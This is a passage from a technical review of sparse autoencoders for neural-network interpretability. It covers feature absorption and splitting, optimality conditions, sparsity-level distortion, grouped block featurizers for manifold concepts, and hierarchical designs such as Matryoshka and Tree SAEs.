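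A clear case comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. One feature fires on tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. It does not fire on "short", but a feature for variants of that word does. The "short" feature's atom has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction learned by a classifier. That is about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off had a far larger effect on the model's ability to name the first letter than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its atom, the effect was no longer significant.

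Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it counts a case only if the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes their place. Remedies such as Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, give up flatness to prevent absorption.

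Splitting is a milder problem than absorption. In one Gemma Scope SAE, "starts with L" is split into two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter, and a researcher who finds both has the whole concept. Absorption leaves exceptions that nobody would guess from the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. A researcher finds them only by checking inputs on which the feature should fire but doesn't.

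### Dorrell's optimality condition

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives absorption from a condition that every pair of features must satisfy at a local minimum of the loss. Dorrell uses the L1 loss of a plain SAE, with unit-length atoms and non-negative strengths but no encoder. The condition follows from requiring that the loss not fall when a little of one feature's activity is added to or subtracted from another's and the atoms adjust.

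For two features d and j, let cos θ be the cosine between their atoms. Let uⱼ be the strength of j on an input, divided by its average strength over all inputs. Then

min uⱼ ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ max uⱼ

where the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which d is off. The full condition checks a feature against all the others jointly, which is stricter.

In the running example, let d be the parent and j the child. Their atoms are perpendicular, so 1 − cos θ = 1. The child is always off when the parent is off, so uⱼ = 0 on those inputs and the condition fails. It would fail at any angle unless the two atoms were identical. Therefore, no optimal feature turns on only when another is active.

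The reason is that strengths can't be negative. Subtracting some of the child's activity from the parent's lowers the L1 penalty, and the child's atom makes up the difference by turning towards the parent. The parent's strength can stay above zero if the child never appears without it. If the child sometimes appeared alone, the subtraction would make the parent's strength negative on those inputs, and raising it on every input to compensate could add more to the penalty than the subtraction removed.

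After absorption, the pair passes the test. The parent feature now fires on 6% of inputs and the joint feature on 4%, and they never fire together. The cosine between their atoms is 0.71, so each feature's range when the other is off must contain 0.29. Both do, since the joint feature ranges from 0 to 25 times its average and the parent feature from 0 to about 17 times its average.

Independent sparse features pass at any angle, which fits the successful experiments above. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", pass if their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs contain none of them. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into exclusive categories. Splitting drops "dog" and gives each breed a feature. Absorption keeps a feature that looks like "dog" but fires only on dogs whose breed has no feature of its own, so Dorrell treats it as splitting with a leftover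 category. Leaving a child such as "labrador" out of the dictionary doesn't help, because the optimal "dog" atom then leans towards the labrador direction.

If an SAE has no feature for a general concept, that is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept, because even an optimal flat dictionary would have broken up the hierarchy.

### Endless splitting and opposite pairs

Larger dictionaries split concepts further. With enough atoms, an optimal dictionary would use at most one per input, and inputs would share an atom only if they lay on the same ray from the bias. This is because a single atom pointing straight at an input reproduces it with a lower L1 penalty than two atoms with different directions, by the triangle inequality. No real SAE is that large, but the result means that how fine the features are depends partly on the number of atoms the researcher chose, and not only on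 the network.

Rays also explain why some features in Gemma 2 SAEs come in pairs whose atoms point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues, whom Dorrell cites, found these pairs among features that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens. Dorrell solves the case where activations vary along a single line. When λ is small, the best bias is the median. If a variable is 0 on 70% of inputs and positive on the rest, the median is 0, the other inputs all lie above it, and one atom is enough. If the variable is 0 on only 30% of inputs, the median is positive, inputs lie on both sides of it, and the optimum needs two opposite atoms. Each atom then fires on at most half of the inputs, as in Sun and colleagues' SAEs. A researcher who named the two features separately would count one variable as two concepts. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths.

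### Testing the condition on unfamiliar data

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model. The SAE was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. Among 3,700 frequently active features (about 14 million ordered pairs), no pair violated the pairwise condition on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia, but some did on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code.

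In one violating pair, a feature that responds to foreign words in English text fires so widely on French pages that a grammatical feature for words like "as" fires only alongside it. On OpenWebText, the two are almost never active together. This hierarchy comes from using the SAE on text it was not made for. Applying the same SAE to other layers had a similar effect, with 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4.

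These results agree with the theory, but the test is easy to pass. A single token on which the child is active without the parent can be enough to pass. No pair failed even at layer 7, where the SAE left 30% of the variance unexplained, about twice as much as at layer 8. Passing also doesn't rule out partial absorption, because the pairwise condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. In the experiment where the child appeared alone 5% of the time, the true features satisfy the condition, yet the SAE learned a partly absorbed version of them.

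### Choosing the wrong sparsity level

The one number that flat sparsity requires, the sparsity level, can also distort features, even those that belong to no hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first was positively correlated with the other four. They then trained a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active features across a batch, and set that average to 1.8 instead of 2. Although the SAE started from the correct dictionary, training moved it away. The atoms for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction, or a negative amount of it when the correlations were negative. The researchers suggest that, in a language model, a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless "minus Harry Potter" component because the two topics rarely occur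 together.

When an input contains more concepts than the SAE can represent at once, the reconstruction loses part of the input, and atoms tilted towards other concepts lose less than correct atoms do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for two features and an SAE that can use only one atom at a time. In their example, the first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second on another 40%, always at strength 1. The correct atoms give an average squared error of 0.40, because the second feature is lost whenever both are present. Tilting the first atom about 32 degrees towards the second reduces the error to 0.15.

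The same happened with 50 planted features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to five active features had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one.

Allowing too many active features per input also mixes features, but many atoms were still correct at 18 active features, whereas every atom was affected at five. An SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 during training ended with the correct features, while one that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered.

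Nobody knows the right number of active features per token for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between atoms as a warning sign, since atoms that have mixed in the same neighbouring features point in more similar directions. In SAEs for the small language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this average rose sharply when the number of active features fell below about 200 per token. Accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks peaked at about the same number. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active features per token.

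The figure of 200 is not a general optimum. The cosine curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range, so it is stronger evidence against low levels than for any particular best level. The right level may also differ between features. In the earlier Gemma Scope study, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter features at 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best level also varied by letter.

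### Do trained SAEs reach the optimum?

Dorrell's condition and the proofs about absorption describe dictionaries that minimise a loss, but training may not find them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested whether it does, using a protocol from MAIS, a research agenda by Lionel Levine. MAIS proves that, for two nested features and exact codes, the best dictionary has one atom on the parent and one on the joint direction, as in the absorption example.

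Plascencia planted 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each was active on one input in 32, so about eight were active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2. In most settings, some features were children that appeared only with their parent. Plascencia trained SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a plain L1 penalty for 200,000 updates each. Ten settings with 20 starting points each gave 200 fits. A fit counted as recovery if every planted feature had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. A merge was an atom almost exactly equal to a positive combination of two planted features.

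No fit recovered the dictionary or contained a merge, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. Across all fits, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between planted and learned features occurred. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, with an average error of at most about a thousandth of the activations' squared length. The codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. In the setting without children, about 123 of the 256 learned features were active on an average input, compared with eight planted features.

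Doubling the number of updates in the best setting for 256 atoms raised the median cosine between a planted feature and its closest atom only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then ran another 3,300 fits across all 165 settings in the protocol, using the small random batches that are standard in practice. Again there were no recoveries and no merges, although a third of these fits had only 128 atoms and could not have recovered 256 features.

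The problem is solvable in principle. Random directions in 64 dimensions have a spark of 65, so if the dictionary were known, every code with up to 32 active atoms would be unique. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *From Superposition to Sparse Codes* that sparse coding can extract features in superposition. The one-pass encoder is a likely obstacle. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/8, so with eight features active, the inner product between an activation and any one atom carries noise of about 0.54, against a signal of 1 to 2. An encoder that accepted every inner product above 1 would let in about eight inactive features per input, as many as are active. Other encoder weights may do better, but a single pass cannot subtract the features already found and search the remainder for others.

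The encoder also complicates the comparison with theory. Plascencia doesn't claim that training missed the minimum of its loss, because the MAIS proof concerns exact codes and only two features. The mismatch with theory could come from the encoder, the number of features, the finite sample or the path of training. Dorrell's pairwise test probably wouldn't detect the problem either. If about half of the features are active on each input, the others still vary widely when any one is off, so the pair passes the test.

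How far this applies to language models depends first on density. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove full recovery only for features so rare that almost every input contains at most one, though their analysis omits the L1 penalty. The experiments in which SAEs succeeded used perpendicular features, which an encoder can read without interference. Plascencia's data, with eight active features in 64 dimensions, is a much harder case, but it may be realistic. If about 200 features are active at once in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional activations, that is one for every 11 or 12 dimensions, compared with one for every eight in Plascencia's data.

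The plain L1 design is a more serious limitation. A TopK SAE limited to eight active features can't produce a code with 123, and these SAEs didn't revive features that had stopped firing, as many current ones do. The density figures count any activation above 10⁻⁸, so some of the activations counted may be negligible. Doubling the dictionary to 512 atoms raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% in one setting, which suggests that dictionary size matters too. The experiment also can't show that nesting is harmless, because the nested children were much rarer than the other features.

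Training sometimes ends where the theory predicts, as Chanin and colleagues found when they observed absorption both with planted features and in real SAEs. Plascencia's fits show that it can also end elsewhere, and that a low reconstruction error doesn't indicate which outcome occurred. Repeating the protocol with TopK and other designs would show how much of the failure is due to plain L1. This would take little compute, as the 3,300 additional fits took less than 30 hours of GPU time.

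## The case for grouped sparsity

A flat prior gives each feature one direction, so the feature's output for an input is a single number. This suits a concept that varies only in degree, but not one whose values form a circle, such as the day of the week or the orientation of a curve, because a circle needs at least two dimensions. Grouped sparsity accommodates such concepts by treating a block of atoms as one feature, so that the strengths within the block can give the position on the circle.

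### Concepts that occupy a region

Bhalla and colleagues found curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, in the activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as the weekday, and plotted the activations along the directions in which the activations varied most. Similar values lay next to each other. The researchers then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement.

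A flat code can still represent a circle, but it may need many atoms. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and only one atom may be active at a time, with non-negative strength. With N evenly spaced atoms, the largest error is sin(π/N), so keeping it below 0.1 takes 32 atoms. Two perpendicular atoms represent the circle exactly if both may be active and their strengths may be negative. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. If a concept covers a sphere in three dimensions and only one atom may be active at a time, reducing the error tenfold takes roughly a hundred times as many atoms.

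Allowing more active atoms doesn't remove the incentive to split, because the L1 penalty is still lower when an input has its own atom. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for a concept whose values are spread evenly over a circle or sphere. If λ is not too large, adding any new direction within the concept's subspace lowers the average L1 loss, even though the original atoms already span that subspace. The proof assumes the best possible code for each input and doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

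### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which features can cover a manifold. In compact capture, the same small set of features fires for every value, and the strengths of the features identify the value. Two features could capture the circle of weekdays this way. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold and the features rarely fire together, as when every weekday has a separate feature. In dilution, many features with overlapping ranges fire at once, and no small set of them accounts for the whole manifold.

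Reconstruction error can be low in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. According to the paper, an ideal sparse code captures the manifold if k atoms span the manifold's subspace, every cosine between atoms is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small. A trained encoder may still miss the manifold under these conditions.

In a test with 48 planted manifolds in 128 dimensions, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the manifolds with about four active features per input. With fewer, they shattered the manifolds, and with many more they diluted them. The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active features. Adding features kept improving a manifold's reconstruction well after they outnumbered the dimensions it occupied, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit,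 and others on years in the same decade. That split is arguably sensible, since the digit and the decade are concepts in their own right.

Researchers can try to regroup features after training. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Features that jointly capture a manifold tend to activate together, while features that shatter it tend to exclude one another. The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unknown group for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Cosine similarity didn't separate the known groups, because features that cover the same manifold need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because features that respond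 to several concepts blur the groups.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) measured how much regrouping helps with planted manifolds. They scored each concept by R², the share of its variance that the matching feature or group reproduces. A plain SAE averaged 0.36. The better of two regrouping methods raised this to 0.65 when concepts occurred independently and 0.59 when they were correlated. A method with blocks built in scored 0.77 in both cases.

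### Deriving the block penalty

The block method comes from Fel and colleagues, who start with an assumption about how activations arise:

x = Σ_g D_g z_g + noise

The sum runs over the few concepts present in the input. D_g holds b orthonormal atoms, and z_g gives a position in the subspace they span. Each concept must therefore fit in a b-dimensional subspace, which is a stronger requirement than having few degrees of freedom. For example, one number is enough to locate a point along a helix, but the helix spans three dimensions.

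They then give each block a "spike-and-slab" prior. With probability 1 − q the block is exactly zero, which is the spike. With probability q its position is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R, which is the slab. If the ball has volume V, an active block has prior density q/V, so switching a block on adds log(V(1 − q)/q) to the negative log probability. Gaussian noise with variance σ² contributes ‖x − x̂‖²/2σ². Multiplying everything by σ² shows that the most probable code minimises

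½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − q)/q)

The penalty doesn't depend on where the code lies inside an active block, but it grows with the block's dimension when R is large. With q at 1% and R at 5, λ/σ² is 6.9 for one dimension, 9.0 for two and 10.9 for three, so each extra dimension must reduce the error enough to offset the larger penalty. If the slab's density instead falls off exponentially with the length of the block's code vector, the same argument gives the group lasso.

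The derivation supports the form of the penalty better than any particular value of λ, because it compares a probability with a density, so the result depends on the units of z. The slab describes a filled ball, whereas the weekdays lie on a circle, so the prior fits a concept's subspace but not its shape. The blocks are also independent, so the prior has no hierarchy among them. If "animal" and "dog" each have a block, the prior does not protect the more general "animal" block from absorption.

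### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard, so Fel and colleagues approximate it with three versions of their block-sparse featurizer. All three have a linear decoder and allow negative strengths. A ReLU would rule out negative strengths, which would confine combinations of two perpendicular atoms to a quarter of their plane.

The Vanilla version has a separate linear encoder and keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖₂. The Grassmannian version keeps the k longest blocks too, but forces the atoms within each block to be perpendicular and reuses the decoder as the encoder, scaled by one learned number. The Group Lasso version again has a separate encoder. It adds the group lasso penalty and selects blocks with the block soft-threshold, which replaces each z_g by

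max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖₂, 0) · z_g

With θ = 1, the block threshold shrinks (3, 4), which has length 5, to (2.4, 3.2) and sets any block shorter than 1 to zero. The ordinary L1 threshold would turn (3, 4) into (2, 3), which points in a different direction. If a concept's values lie on a circle, this would change the concept's value, whereas the block threshold changes only the concept's strength.

### Recovering planted manifolds

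To test the three designs, Fel and colleagues planted 128 concepts in 128 dimensions. Half were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each input was the sum of four concepts, with no added noise. The researchers matched each concept to the block whose firing best predicted its presence and computed R² for that block alone.

| Method | Average R² per concept |
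|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| TopK SAE | about 0.53 |
| Oracle given the true active subspaces | 0.99 |

The scoring is generous to the SAE because it lets each concept use as many of the best-fitting atoms as the concept has dimensions. The test still favours blocks, since the data follow the same model the researchers used to derive the penalty, and the results show each method at its best settings. It does show that blocks can recover such concepts when the data fit that model, and that a flat code of the same kind does much worse.

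Two rival methods with multi-dimensional features also did poorly at first. One, a mixture model, assumes a single region produces each activation, so it can't represent a sum of four. Its R² rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when the researchers added up several of its regions. This suggests that the model's subspaces were largely right despite the wrong rule for combining them.

### How many dimensions a concept uses

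Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction can't determine the right block size. Fel and colleagues therefore count the bits needed to transmit an activation, including which blocks are active, their strengths, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Grouping atoms into blocks reduces the bits needed to specify which atoms are active. Identifying 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits, while identifying 48 of 12,288 separate atoms takes about 449, though both choices activate 48 atoms.

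They applied this to DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and allowed an error of 20% of the variance, which left image classification and segmentation almost unaffected. For the Grassmannian version, blocks needed fewer bits than single atoms at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and the best block size was between two and four. For the Vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, so in some settings blocks did not reduce the number of bits. The paper notes that the minima are shallow and that the general trend is more reliable than any exact size.

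A second estimate came from blocks with 16 dimensions available, whose average stable rank was only two to four. Stable rank gives little weight to directions with small variance. By the paper's effective rank, which counts minor directions more fully, Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten of the 16 dimensions. The estimate of two to four is therefore best read as the number of dominant directions in a typical DINOv3 concept.

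### Curves, light and shadow

InceptionV1, an early image classifier from Google, contains well-known neurons that detect curves, each tuned to a narrow range of orientations. SAE features filled most of the gaps between these neurons, but each feature also covered only a narrow range. Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian block that stayed active at every orientation.

The 16-dimensional block also captured more than a circle. As a curve turned through 360°, 59% of the variation in the block's output followed a pattern that repeats once per turn. Patterns that repeat two and three times per turn accounted for 18% and 12%. The twice-per-turn pattern is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which explains why some curve neurons respond to both. To rule out an artefact, the researchers gave the block an input with only the once-per-turn pattern and matching noise, and the other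 two patterns then accounted for only 0.04% each. Each pattern takes up two dimensions, so this concept uses at least six, and a block of size three would have missed part of it.

To test DINOv3, researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a moving simulated sun and searched for blocks whose output changed with the lighting. One block tracked the amount of light reaching the object and another tracked the amount of cast shadow, regardless of the object. This is good evidence that the network represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence that blocks are needed to capture it. The main result is that a single number, the block's length, tracks brightness, and a single direction might do that too. Running the same search over SAE features would test this.

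The researchers also tested whether blocks affect a model's output. In the image generator SDXL, they set a block for pretzels to different values seen in real activations, and the generated pretzels changed with the value. But they doubt that the same prior suits language, and suspect that blocks would fit language as badly as single directions fit manifolds in vision.

### An earlier failure on language models

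Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann had already spent several months on grouped SAEs for language models, with little success. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels describes a test with 1,600 planted ellipses in 200 dimensions, with an average of 16 active per input. Two ordinary SAEs placed their atoms in the right planes but recovered only about half of the variance. The SAE with twice as many features used about twice as many atoms per plane, a clear case of splitting.

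The researchers then put the features in pairs and applied the group lasso. At first, both atoms in a pair became copies of the same vector, because this lowers the penalty. One atom at strength 1 gives the pair a length of 1, but two copies at strength ½ produce the same output with a length of 0.71. An extra penalty on similar atoms within a pair made them perpendicular, but several pairs still covered each plane, and the researchers never solved this problem.

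That outcome was unavoidable with non-negative strengths, because two perpendicular atoms can then cover only a quarter of a circle. The later methods allow signed strengths, which removes this limit, and the Grassmannian version rules out duplicates by design. But the test by Fel and colleagues was also easier, with one active dimension for every 17 available, compared with about one for every six in Engels's data. Success on that test doesn't show that the new methods would have solved Engels's problem.

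On layer 7 of GPT-2, the paired SAE explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE at the same sparsity, and the two features in a pair often fired on the same tokens. But the planes they spanned contained little of interest. Engels also looked at the 25 features that responded most to month names. In the ReLU SAE, most fired on a single month. In the paired SAE, many fired on several neighbouring months, and about half of the 25 were paired with another feature in the set. This is a step towards capture, but both SAEs still needed many features to cover the circle. A version that selected a fixed number of groups worked especially badly.

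### Wider groups on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi returned to layer 7 of GPT-2 with signed strengths and larger groups. Their method has 4,096 groups of six atoms and keeps the 20 longest groups for each token. It also multiplies each group's encoder and decoder together and penalises the sum of the product's singular values, which shrinks dimensions that the group doesn't need. The comparison SAEs had the same number of atoms and 120 active features, to match the 20 active groups of six.

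| Measure | Grouped | Best flat or Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language modelling performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of predictions from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, months and colours. The absorption scores are not quite comparable, because the grouped method gets credit for a whole group and the others only for single features. Member prediction, such as identifying which weekday a text mentions, is a fairer test because every method could use up to six atoms. The lower score for written descriptions is unsurprising, since one description has to cover everything a group responds to.

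Group width had a large effect. With groups of two, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best ungrouped score. Engels also tested groups of two, so narrow groups may be one reason the earlier results were disappointing. The results don't explain why selecting a fixed number of groups worked here and failed before.

In Mistral-7B, one group contained the months as a complete ring in calendar order. In prompts that called for a month name, removing this group's subspace from the activation reduced the probability of one from 86.1% to 40.9%. Adding the group's direction to other prompts raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7% at the higher of two strengths. Random directions had almost no effect. The group clearly affects the model's output, but the model could still often name a month without it.

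### Group size and membership

Blocks can split concepts, as SAE features do. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the Grassmannian version on 128 planted concepts with settings chosen to suit it, and some concepts were still split between two blocks, even when there were exactly 128 blocks. When they allowed eight active blocks instead of the correct four, every concept split.

When two blocks split a concept, their parts were nearly perpendicular, and each covered variation that the other missed. Both blocks had begun to specialise in the concept early in training and then drifted apart. But across ten runs with different random starts, every concept ended up in a single block at least once. The splitting therefore seems to come from training rather than from the concepts themselves, and the uniqueness theorems for blocks don't cover training.

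Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with Tournament Top-K, a rule that considers blocks in order of length and skips any that overlaps with one already chosen. Because only one of two competing blocks can be chosen, each must learn to reproduce the whole concept alone. Once the two are similar enough, the one chosen more often represents the concept permanently. On correlated data, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 77% to 90%. In the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still split among several ordinary blocks.

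Choosing the size of the blocks is harder. If every block has three dimensions, one block may absorb up to three unrelated one-dimensional concepts. A mixture of sizes should prevent this, but Jerpelea and Ananthram could not get it to work. Larger blocks tend to produce longer vectors, so they were selected too often. Dividing by the expected length favored one-dimensional blocks instead, and penalizing each block for its size also failed. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but training didn't reach it. Once a block of the wrong size represented a concept, moving that concept to another block would have raised the loss for a long time. The penalty used by Dalili and Mahdavi helps only partly. In their synthetic test, it lowered the effective rank of groups matched to one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, still far from 1.

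Deciding which atoms belong in each group is a similar problem. Engels shuffled the atoms among groups at the start of training, and the SAE couldn't bring related atoms back together. The group lasso gives a lower loss once related atoms share a group, but does little to move training towards that arrangement. Attempts to learn the groups worked on simple data in which groups never occurred together, but the results became distorted when they did. A feature may also belong in several groups, which non-overlapping groups don't allow.

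The group lasso favours grouping atoms that fire together, whether they describe one multi-dimensional concept or several correlated one-dimensional ones, so even a coherent group can be ambiguous. For example, one GPT-2 group found by Dalili and Mahdavi responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. It could be a single feature for time or four concepts placed in the same group.

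### Guidance from labelled objects

One response is to specify what each group should represent. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) adds object labels to the Vanilla block-sparse featurizer, using DINOv3 activations for photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. For each category, the method initializes the atoms of one group with the main directions among that category's patches. After a period of ordinary training, it chooses a group for each category and adds two losses. One trains the group to reproduce the difference between the object and its surroundings, and the other trains the group so that its length indicates which patches contain the object.

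The researchers used 75 groups for 75 categories and asked AI reviewers whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same group shared a specific meaning, such as the same object part. The reviewers found a shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs for the guided version, 83.4% for SLiCS (an earlier method with a separate dictionary for each category) and 59.9% for the unguided version. A version with the same object losses but random starting atoms and fixed loss weights scored 67.9%, so most of the gain came from the starting atoms, the adjustable weights or both. These scores depend on the judgment of language models, though a second model from another company also ranked the guided version first.

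Some of the benefit extended to categories whose labels the researchers had withheld. Using one group per withheld category, the method detected 66.1% of the images containing that category, compared with 59.2% for the version with random starting atoms. Both had a false-positive rate of about 5%. The gain is modest, and the researchers still needed labels afterwards to pick the group for each category.

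In larger models with 4,096 groups, guidance doubled the share of the object's contrast with its surroundings that a single group could reproduce, from 21.4% to 42.8%. Almost all of this gain came from the object losses. Explained variance fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. Even with labels and twelve dimensions per group, more than half of the contrast still lay outside the chosen group. Guidance also requires someone to name the concepts in advance, so it helps less with concepts that nobody has thought to label. Researchers must still choose the group size by hand.

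## The case for hierarchical sparsity

Neither a flat code nor separate blocks can express that every corgi is a dog and every dog is an animal. Language models seem to represent this kind of hierarchy in their activations. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding by Kiho Park and colleagues that a model represents "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. An activation that contains "corgi" therefore also contains "dog", so the "dog" feature should stay active when the "corgi" feature fires.

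Flat SAEs often break this rule through absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on Lily, because a separate Lily feature fired instead. Anyone studying only the larger SAE could miss that the model treats Lily as a female name. A hierarchical prior is meant to let the SAE add a Lily feature while the general feature still fires on Lily.

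### Making general features work alone

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in order and trains several dictionaries at once. Each dictionary contains all the features of the smaller ones. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder computes one code, and the loss adds up one reconstruction error for each dictionary:

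Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ features alone. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features, which favours features that apply to many inputs. Later features can be more specialised because they only need to reconstruct what the earlier ones leave out.

The animal and dog example shows how this discourages absorption. The parent appears alone on 6% of inputs and with the child on 4%. Both features always have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. In this example, the small dictionary holds only the parent feature and the full one holds both. The table gives the average squared errors, excluding the sparsity penalty.

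| Atoms | Small dictionary | Full dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed pair | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| True pair | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Parent tilted 17° towards the child, child perpendicular to it | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

An absorbed parent feature does not activate on dogs, so the small dictionary misses those inputs completely. An L1 penalty would still favour absorption only if λ exceeded about 1.7, which is very high for features of strength 1.

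However, the true atoms don't give the lowest error. A parent atom that leans towards "dog" lets the small dictionary recover part of what it would otherwise miss, while slightly increasing the error on animals that aren't dogs. With several children, the parent leans towards all of them, and each child's atom then has to subtract its siblings' directions. This may explain a result in *From Flat to Hierarchical* by Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025). A Matryoshka SAE trained on a planted tree avoided absorption but gave sibling atoms negative overlaps that the true atoms didn't have.

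Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern in *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*. In the Gemma configuration, the first 2,048 atoms are used in all five reconstructions, so an early atom that captures something meaningless affects every level. They analyze a simple linear projection instead of the SAE itself, so they identify a possible weakness but don't show how serious it is. They propose training a second SAE on the atoms of the first, which could combine "barrel" and "drum" into "cylinder".

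### Letting a child fire only with its parent

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which features are children of which. Muchane and colleagues build these parent-child links into the architecture with a mixture of experts. A top-level SAE encodes the activation and keeps its 32 strongest features. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE, called an expert, which runs only if that feature is among the 32. The expert projects the activation into four dimensions, selects one of 16 child features, and adds the result to the parent's contribution. A larger version uses eight dimensions and 64 children.

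Allowing only one active child per parent suits mutually exclusive values, such as breeds of dog. To keep the parents from doing nothing but switch their children on and off, the loss includes a tenth of the error that the top level makes on its own. The hierarchy adds little computation, since most experts are inactive on any given input.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) combines a strict parent rule with cumulative reconstruction. It divides the features into two or four layers and gives each feature at most one parent in an earlier layer. If a parent's strength is zero, the method sets its children's strengths to zero too. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer and all the layers before it must together reconstruct the activation.

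The method adjusts the tree during training by moving children that have stopped firing to parents with a lot of reconstruction error left to explain. At intervals, it adds up the error on the inputs where each parent fires, then chooses how many children each parent gets so that the smallest error per child is as large as possible. If two parents have errors of 6 and 3 and there are three children to place, the first parent gets two and the second gets one. In a four-layer tree, these moves reduced the share of dead features almost to zero in every layer, compared with 8% in one layer without them.

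### What determines the child's direction

The rule that a child fires only with its parent doesn't determine the child's direction, because adding any multiple of the parent's direction to it still satisfies the rule. Cao and colleagues show that the rule doesn't even ensure that the two features are related. In one of their SAEs, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was active whenever a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The time feature was only weakly active on those words, but the rule counts any activation above zero as firing. Another feature had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so it qualified as the parent of most of the interpretable features.

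Requiring the child to be perpendicular to its parent determines the child's direction. In the earlier example with parent direction (1, 0), the child must be (0, 1), apart from its sign and length. In a deeper tree, a feature has to be perpendicular to all its ancestors. The resulting direction is correct only if the network represents concepts this way. The main evidence for that assumption is Park and colleagues' finding that parents and children tend to occupy perpendicular subspaces.

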